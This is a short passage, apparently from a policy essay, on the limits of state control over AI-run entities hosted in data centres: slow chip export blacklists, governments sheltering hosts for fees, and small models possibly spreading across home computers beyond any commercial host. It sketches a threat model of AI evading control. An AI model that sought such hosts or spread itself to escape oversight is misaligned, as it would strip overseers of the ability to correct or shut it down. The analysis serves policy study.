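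A state that controls the supply of chips has some influence abroad, but using it can be slow. American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist only in November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But a blacklist mainly limits future purchases, so a data centre that already has enough chips could keep serving an AI-run entity for years.

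A government might protect a data centre that hosts an AI-run entity because it wants the fees or uses the entity's services itself. Other states could block payments to the data centre or cut its network connections, but this would also hurt its honest customers. States would have even fewer means of control if small models became able to spread across home computers, because there would be no commercial host to license or order to act.
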